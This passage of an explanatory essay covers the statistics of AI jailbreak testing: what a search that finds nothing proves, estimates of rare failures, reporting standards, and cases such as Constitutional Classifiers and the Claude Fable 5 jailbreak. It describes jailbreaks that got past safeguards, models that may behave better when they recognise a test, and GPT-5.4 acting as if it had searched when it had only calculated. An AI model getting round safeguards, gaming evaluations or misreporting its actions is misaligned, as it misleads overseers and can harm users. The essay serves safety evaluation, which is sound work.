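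Output is easier to check when people can tell whether it is harmful. Ball and colleagues prove that even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail when the harm is hard to judge, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that edit a prompt before the model reads it, as SmoothLLM does. Some companies mark AI-generated text with a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, and try to make it survive editing. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark can survive certain edits, then some model has jailbreaks that survive the same edits. So there may be models whose jailbreaks aren't fragile in the way SmoothLLM requires.

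Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make AI systems safe, and that auditors need access to the model's weights. That conclusion is too strong for systems with a narrow purpose. The railway company's list of 500 replies is a filter outside the model, and if people can judge those replies, the filter works for any model.

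## What a search that found nothing says about the failure rate

Developers of general-purpose chatbots usually have no certificate that covers every prompt. Their testers either find a jailbreak or get a *clean result*, a search that ended without finding a failing input. A clean result doesn't prove that no failing input exists, but if the tester picked the prompts at random, it puts an upper limit on the failure rate among prompts picked the same way.

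Suppose a system fails on exactly one of a billion prompts, and users send all of them equally often. The claim that no prompt fails is false, but the *failure rate*, the probability that a random prompt fails, is only one in a billion. If users send the failing prompt half the time, the rate rises to one half, although the system hasn't changed. The failure rate therefore depends on both the system and the *distribution of prompts*, which is how likely each prompt is to be sent. If the system's output is random, a trial is one prompt and one reply, and the failure rate is the probability that the reply is harmful.

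### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a distribution on which the model's failure rate is p. Each prompt has probability 1 − p of producing no failure, so the chance that the tester finds no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To get an upper bound on p, we look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

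If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.03%, fewer than 5% of tests this size would find no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.03%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. Some papers, including *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, divide the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, which raises the 3 to about 3.7.

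Suppose the deployed system receives a billion prompts a day from the same distribution. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. At the upper bound, this gives 0.0003 × 10⁹ = 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out 300,000. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion trials without a failure.

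| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 prompts give a clean result | Average failures per billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,000 |

The multiplication assumes that the failure rate is the same in service as in the test. The paper also assumes that the runs are independent, and it warns that its formula doesn't model adversarial behavior.

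### When an attacker chooses the prompts

The rule of three works because the tester and the users draw prompts from the same distribution, but an attacker doesn't draw from it. Suppose a system fails on every prompt that contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one ordinary prompt in a billion. A test of 10,000 ordinary prompts will almost certainly find no failures, and the bound of 0.03% will be correct for ordinary users. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can make the system fail every time by putting it in every prompt.

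Kaur makes the general argument that the prompts that cause harm may be almost absent from the test distribution yet make up nearly all of the prompts in use. So without some assumption that links the two distributions, a test that finds no failures puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) expresses the risk in deployment as

p · ℓ₁ + (1 − p) · ℓ₀,

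where p is the share of deployed prompts that belong to some hidden class, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the average harm inside and outside that class. If the system always fails inside the class and never outside it, the risk is simply p. Say the class makes up 1% of deployed prompts but only a millionth of test prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts then has a 99% chance of coming out clean, while a service with a billion prompts a day fails ten million times a day.

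Test prompts can differ from real ones even when nobody is attacking. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On one measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. Because the real queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

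A tester could instead sample attacks from an automated attacker, such as a language model trained to write jailbreaks. A search that finds nothing puts an upper bound on that attacker's success rate, but not on the success rate of a different attacker or of the same one after further training. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) points out that a statistical certificate also doesn't cover an adversary who holds back during the assessment and acts afterward.

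### How far a clean result should change the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell a tester how much more confident to be. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses about a system: that its harm rate is some unacceptable value u, or that it is an acceptable value s, usually half of u. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

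Λ = ((1 − u)/(1 − s))ⁿ.

By Bayes' theorem, the tester multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by the likelihood ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the unsafe hypothesis is a harm rate of 1% and the safe one is 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 gives a likelihood ratio of Λ ≈ 0.07. A tester who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of the unsafe one from 50% to about 7%. But if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result gives Λ ≈ 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. The evidence is weak in this case because a system with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

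A tester might instead want a system with a given harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing. For a harm rate of 1%, this takes 299 prompts, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For 0.1%, it takes 2,995. Both figures are close to 3/p, where p is the harm rate, which is the rule of three solved for the number of prompts.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds that the system is unsafe. The regulator should approve it only if those odds fall to 1 in 100 or lower. By Kaur's calculation, that requires 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

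For any limit on the number of prompts, there is a harm rate below which a clean result can't halve the odds that the rate is u rather than s. If s is half of u, this boundary is about 1.4/N for a test of N prompts. With Kaur's assumed limit of 100,000 prompts, it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one prompt in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. A laboratory that could run a million prompts would lower the boundary to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

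For an absence claim, we set s to zero in the same formula. The likelihood ratio becomes (1 − u)ⁿ, which makes a clean result about twice as informative, measured by the logarithm of the ratio. But for any n, the ratio is almost 1 if u is small enough. Random testing can therefore give strong evidence against a particular failure rate, but never against every rate above zero.

A single failure, by contrast, proves that a failing input exists but may reveal little about the failure rate. It can even favor the lower of two rates. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts would produce about five failures on average, so exactly one failure is about seven times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

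### Whether the search would have found anything

Red-teamers don't pick prompts at random, so Kaur replaces the two harm rates in the formulas with q₁, the probability that the whole search succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀, the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The table uses illustrative values and starts from a 50% probability that the system is unsafe.

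| Success against an unsafe system (q₁) | Success against a safe system (q₀) | Factor after one clean search | New probability that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |

All three searches succeed equally often against unsafe systems. But the last one usually succeeds against safe systems too, so if it fails, the tester has no reason to think the system is safe.

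A search can succeed against a safe system because "safe" here means that the risk is acceptable, so some inputs may still fail, and because judges sometimes flag harmless outputs. If the claim is instead that no failing input exists, and people correctly check every flag, then q₀ is zero.

It is hard to estimate q₁, which depends on what kind of unsafe system the tester has in mind. A search might nearly always find obvious failures but almost never find one that depends on a particular phrase. Kaur recommends running the search on a reference model that is known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur finds that they almost never report how often the search succeeds on them. The estimate will be too high if the system under test behaves better when it recognizes a test.

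### Prompts that resemble one another

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent, which is often false. Benchmarks often contain many variations of a few templates, and a system that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. Suppose the 10,000 prompts are 25 variations on each of 400 templates, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so the test is equivalent to about 2,900 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. If all 25 variations always gave the same result, the test would be equivalent to only 400 prompts, and the bound would be 0.75%. Kaur warns that this correction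 is only approximate for rare events, and recommends a statistical model that accounts for agreement within groups directly.

Prompts in an adaptive search are even less independent. If an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would need a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

The failure rate also depends on whether a tester counts prompts or replies. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 reported four bad results on 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Kaur notes that these figures give a failure rate per prompt but not per reply, because the document doesn't report how many replies were harmful. The rate per reply matters more to users, since they receive individual replies.

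### One prompt and all its possible replies

A tester can also keep the prompt the same and study only the randomness in the reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

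Part of that increase could come from the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if every reply were harmless. But for another model, Olmo-3-7B, the judge used in the test flagged at least one reply to only 17.9% of the requests. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless they are much more common on Llama's replies.

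Lin and colleagues use the term *jailbreak oracle problem* for the question of whether any single harmful reply to a prompt is probable enough. When their search returns "yes", it also returns the reply. It returns "no" when it runs out of time without finding one, so a "no" is provisional.

A complete search can make the "no" definitive. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a tool that calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a reply to one prompt is harmful. The possible replies form a tree, in which each branch adds a token. The tool repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished reply and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. It applies the harm test to replies that are complete. Suppose that after some time the probabilities are as follows:

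| First word of the reply | Harmless | Harmful | Not yet resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.65 | 0 | 0.05 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The probability of harm is between 0.12 and 0.30. It would be 0.30 if every unresolved reply turned out to be harmful. These bounds are certain for this prompt and harm test, and they can only get tighter as the search continues.

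The tree has exponentially many branches, but few of them can be probable. At any given length, the probabilities of all possible openings add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 can each have a probability above 0.001. For replies of up to 32 tokens, the tool could explore all such openings with fewer than 32,000 runs of the model. But the less probable replies may be so numerous that their total probability is still large.

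Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 300 prompts for each of three kinds of harm. They called a prompt risky if the probability of harm was certain to be above 10%, and safe if it was certain to be at most 10%. Of the 300 prompts designed to produce toxic text, 54 were risky for Qwen3-4B, 142 were safe and 104 were unresolved. For Gemma-3-12B, 281 were risky and one was safe. Testing each prompt took about two minutes.

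BEAVER's upper and lower bounds on Qwen3-4B's rate of toxic replies were still 22 percentage points apart on average. Ordinary sampling can give a tighter upper bound if a tester accepts 95% confidence instead of certainty. BEAVER's limit of 2,500 model runs per prompt is enough to sample about 78 replies of 32 tokens. If all of them were harmless, the rule of three would give an upper bound of just under 4%. BEAVER also requires the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it needs more computation as replies get longer.

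*Bounded continuation analysis*, the method in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (October 2026), explores a much smaller tree by keeping only the most likely tokens at each step. A judge then identifies which of the resulting replies are harmful, and their probabilities are added up. On 100 harmful requests, four models never gave a harmful reply when they always chose the most likely token. But the summed probability of harmful replies was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models, and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

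These figures are estimates and don't give an upper bound. In the paper's search experiments, the tree had at most two tokens at each of eight steps. If those two tokens together had a probability of 0.9 at every step, the tree would include only 43% of the model's replies. The judge also evaluates only the first eight tokens, and a reply that starts by agreeing to help may turn out to be harmless. Still, on a subset of the requests, prompts with higher estimates tended to produce more harmful replies when the researchers sampled 100 complete replies to each.

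Neither method's result applies to any other prompt, because changing the prompt can change every probability in the tree. When the researchers put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest result, the probability of harmful output rose from 0.004 to about 0.91 for the Qwen models and from 0.211 to 0.782 for Mistral. The Qwen models looked much safer than Mistral on the original requests but did worse with the templates.

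Even harmless rewording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. A tight bound for the original wording would be too low by a factor of about two million for the new one.

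Wadhwa and colleagues extend their method to many prompts by drawing 300 at random from a large set of requests and adversarial instructions. They conclude with 95% confidence that on at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy set, each of the five models has more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. The result for each sampled prompt is certain, but extending the results to the whole set is a statistical inference, and it doesn't cover prompts outside that set.

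### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a test produces no failures, near misses may still show how common failures are likely to be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a harmful reply. Two refused queries may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. The highest probabilities in a small sample of queries can indicate what to expect in a larger one.

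Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have roughly a one in 2,400 chance of producing harm.

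To fit this pattern, Jones and colleagues give each query the score −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

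They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the share was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so a few forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

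To save computation, most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful text instead of the total probability of harmful replies. The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, far less than the increase from 10,000 test prompts to a billion a day. They also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model, and both assumptions fail when someone invents a new kind of jailbreak.

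Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful reply. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies much more often, then correct the estimate for this change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply with probability 0.2 and the original gives it with probability 0.0001, each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But if the altered model rarely gives some kinds of harmful reply that the original can give, a small sample will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low.

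They used these estimates to predict the worst result on new queries, and the predictions were accurate. However, they made the predictions from a random 30% of one set of reworded requests and checked them on the other 70%, so the check didn't involve new kinds of request or a much larger number of queries.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in stages, using only a model's replies. The method generates random prompts, keeps the ones with the most severe results, and searches similar prompts for worse ones. If one prompt in ten passes at each of four stages, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The paper applies this method to extremely long or repetitive replies from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries.

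This works well for length because a reply can be somewhat too long before it is extremely long. It would be much less useful for a system that refuses completely until a prompt contains the right phrase, because no intermediate results would guide the search. The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often users will see the behavior.

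OpenAI has a more direct way to estimate a model's failure rate after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and measure how often it misbehaves. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for a behavior in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

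Before the study, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and an audit after release found none. At a billion replies a day, a behavior just below that threshold would still occur almost 30,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues also note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. By the formula for a clean result, the chance of missing it is about 90%. They suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterward, but that would not reveal failures that arise only when users do something new with the new model.

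## How to report a found jailbreak and a clean result

Readers can judge a clean result only if the tester says which prompts they tried and how they tried them. A jailbreak report needs similar detail, because a developer must be able to reproduce a failure to fix it.

### When the search finds a jailbreak

A report of a found jailbreak should contain:

- the exact version of the system under test, including its filters, and the date of the test
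- the settings, such as the decoding method, the available tools and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers
- the full prompt, including any earlier messages
- the full output
- the harm test, and who or what applied it
- the reproduction rate, such as 12 harmful outputs in 50 attempts

The developer needs the reproduction rate to check a fix. If the prompt used to work 24% of the time and now fails 50 times in a row, something has almost certainly changed, because on the old system that would happen in about one in a million runs of 50 attempts. If the prompt used to work only 1% of the time, it would fail 50 times in a row on the old system in about 61% of such runs, so the developer needs many more attempts.

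A jailbreak prompt and its output can be dangerous to publish. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report on jailbreaks. They sent the full version to the AI companies before publication, and they offer it on request to governments, developers and established security researchers. A tester who keeps a prompt secret can publish its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If the tester reveals the prompt later, anyone can check that it matches the hash.

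Readers will also want to know how serious the jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the rating is 0, whatever the other scores.

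The rating therefore depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbroken model would have been dangerous if it had found the flaw before any other tool could, but every scanner detects it today, so the same output would now rate 0. A jailbreak rated 0 can still disprove an absence claim if the harm test in that claim marks its output as harmful.

### When the search finds nothing

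A report of a clean result also needs the system version, the settings and the test used to judge harm. In place of the failing prompt, it should describe the set of prompts searched, the testers' access to the system, their effort and their rule for stopping.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published enough detail about its July 2026 leaderboard to fill in such a report. The table shows the entries for Claude Fable 5, one of four models in which Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak.

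| Item | FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| System and settings | The public version in the week of July 13, 2026, with medium reasoning in the first stage and high reasoning for any jailbreak that advanced |
| Prompts searched | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques, out of more than 100 million possible ones |
| Access | Ordinary chat through the developer's programming interface, without tools |
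| Effort | 40 harmful requests per combination in the first stage, or 60,000 in total |
| Harm test | Three automated scores per reply, with success on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field needed for a universal jailbreak |
| Stopping rule | Test every combination once, and drop it in any field where it succeeds on fewer than half of the first requests |

Someone could easily turn this into an overclaim:

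*Claude Fable 5 cannot be jailbroken.*

A correct version would be:

*In the week of July 13, 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 fixed combinations of known jailbreak techniques on Claude Fable 5, and its automated judge found none that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any of five fields.*

The second sentence would still be true if someone found a jailbreak the next day. It doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which FAR.AI left out, or a combination that works on 60% of requests. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), likewise says the clean results are "not a certificate of safety."

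The words "its automated judge" matter too, because the judge can miss real jailbreaks. If it missed 23.6% of them here, as it did in the labeled sample from other models, a combination that worked on every request would be scored as working on only about 76%, barely above the threshold. One that worked on 90% would be scored at about 69%, and FAR.AI wouldn't count it. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they reported.

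FAR.AI also estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations from its toolkit. It was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two leaderboard models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, the estimate was more than $14,000. That figure is a statistical lower limit for an attacker who uses the same toolkit. An attacker with a better method might spend much less, and if none of the toolkit's combinations work, no amount spent trying them would be enough.

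The stopping rule matters because developers often fix each jailbreak as testers find it. If testers spend 3,000 hours on a system and the developer makes the last change after 2,990 hours, the final version has had only ten hours of testing. Testers should also report every search they made. If a developer commissions ten searches and publishes only the one that found nothing, readers will get the wrong impression even if that report is accurate.

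### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one of the largest published searches for jailbreaks by human testers. Anthropic used written rules about permitted and forbidden content to train classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

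No tester got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. With a similar level of detail to that model's, nobody got more than six. The testers extracted some harmful information, so the result was clean only for universal jailbreaks. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by that choice of goal, and argued that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Readers can see the gap only because the paper gives the number of questions answered as well as the verdict.

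One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged a reply, and they attributed the result to this error rather than to the classifiers. That is reasonable for a claim about the classifiers, but it would be wrong to leave the report out of a claim about the whole system, because the error let harmful text reach the testers.

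The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be suitable for general use. The researchers trained improved classifiers to block information about chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. But the testers had spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so their clean result didn't apply to the improved system.

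In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer system to the public. VentureBeat reported that the challenge had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and asked participants to beat them all with a single jailbreak. Four people passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. This proves that the public version had one, but not that the prototype did, because the filters and questions were different.

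### GPT-5.5 and its successor

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI reports in the model's system card, which describes its safety tests, that the institute found a universal jailbreak of the safeguards against cyberattacks. The jailbreak took experts six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

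OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute for checking had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. The system card therefore shows that a pre-release version had a universal jailbreak, but not whether that jailbreak worked on the released version. OpenAI also says that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate external testing campaigns. That result covers only jailbreaks those testers had already found.

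FAR.AI tested the public version of GPT-5.5 in the week of June 29, 2026, and found no universal jailbreak. This doesn't contradict the institute's jailbreak, because both the system and the search had changed. OpenAI's updates may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed combinations may have missed something that experts could find in six hours. Retrying the institute's jailbreak on the public version would show whether that jailbreak still worked.

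For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card says the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks the testers reported.

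GPT-5.6 Sol then withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's July test. So earlier versions of at least one of the two leaderboard models that withstood them had been successfully attacked several times. The leaderboard result doesn't show whether a later attack succeeded against either model, so anyone relying on it should look for newer findings about the version they use.

### The jailbreak reported in Claude Fable 5

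Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces the order to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

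Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware, presidential adviser David Sacks said that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

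Anthropic disputed that the output was dangerous, not that the model had produced it. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set Fable 5's filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the reported technique got only into that margin.

The two sides were in effect using different harm tests. The Amazon researchers had found a failing input if any output the filters should have blocked counts as harmful, but on Anthropic's evidence they hadn't if the output must give an attacker something that other models don't. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second test and later built the same comparison into its severity scale, but outsiders can check the comparison by giving the same task to other models.

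Anthropic also said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon finding was much narrower, so it doesn't contradict this. The total is hard to interpret, though, because readers can't tell from it how many of those hours went into testing the released version.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that, it says, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that in the cases the filter misses, the model may provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. A full report would include the number of attempts and the test used to judge harm.

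The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". That is encouraging, but readers can't tell from this statement how long the researchers searched or what they tried. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

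### Why a patch makes a new system

The Claude Fable 5 that returned in July had a new filter, so it was a different system under test from the June version, even though the name was the same. After any such change, testers need to retry the inputs that caused failures before, since the fix may not have worked. They also need to search again, because the new system may fail on prompts that the old one handled safely.

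An update can reduce the jailbreaks found in one field but not in others. In FAR.AI's tests, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. A tester who retried only the biology jailbreaks would have concluded that the update made the model safer.

An old jailbreak sometimes keeps working. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a publicly known way around an earlier model's safeguards also worked, unmodified, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the old prompt stops working, testers should still try variations of it, because the developer may have trained a filter to recognize little more than the reported wording.

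A clean result does carry over after one kind of change. Suppose a developer adds a filter that can only replace an output with a fixed, harmless refusal. For any single prompt, the new system gives either the old output or the refusal, so the filter can't create a new failing input.

Few real changes are this simple. When Fable 5's new filter blocks a request, the system sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may give an answer that Fable 5 would never have given. In a longer conversation, even a fixed refusal changes the text the model reads next. Retraining the model can change its output on every prompt, including those in the old test.

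### Continuous testing and severe harms

There is a good case for testing a system throughout its life, since each change to it can invalidate a clean result and attackers keep inventing new methods. OpenAI says it runs automated red-teaming continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use, and that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said in June that it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. Continued testing and monitoring give a company a chance to find a jailbreak before attackers do, or to fix it sooner if attackers find it first.

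Continuous testing is much less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* points out that the developer can't patch copies people already have, so a jailbreak may work on them indefinitely. Red-teaming before release therefore matters more for these models.

A more basic objection is that "we found nothing" is too weak an assurance for the most severe harms. If a jailbreak could help someone build a biological weapon, one success might cause a disaster. Attackers who find a jailbreak have no reason to report it, and a patch can't take back the information they already have. Anthropic expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks of its safeguards.

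The objection is right about the evidence, but it doesn't settle what a government should require. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* makes a similar criticism. Nobody has proved any general-purpose chatbot free of jailbreaks, so requiring such a proof before release would currently amount to banning these chatbots. A government might still decide that some capabilities are dangerous enough to justify a ban.

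Developers can also rely less on nobody finding a jailbreak. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to selected organizations, and OpenAI reserves some of its models' cyber capabilities for users whose identity it has checked. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks. These measures limit who can misuse a model and may help a company stop an attack in progress. Monitoring is more useful against an attacker who needs many answers over weeks or months than against one who needs a single answer.
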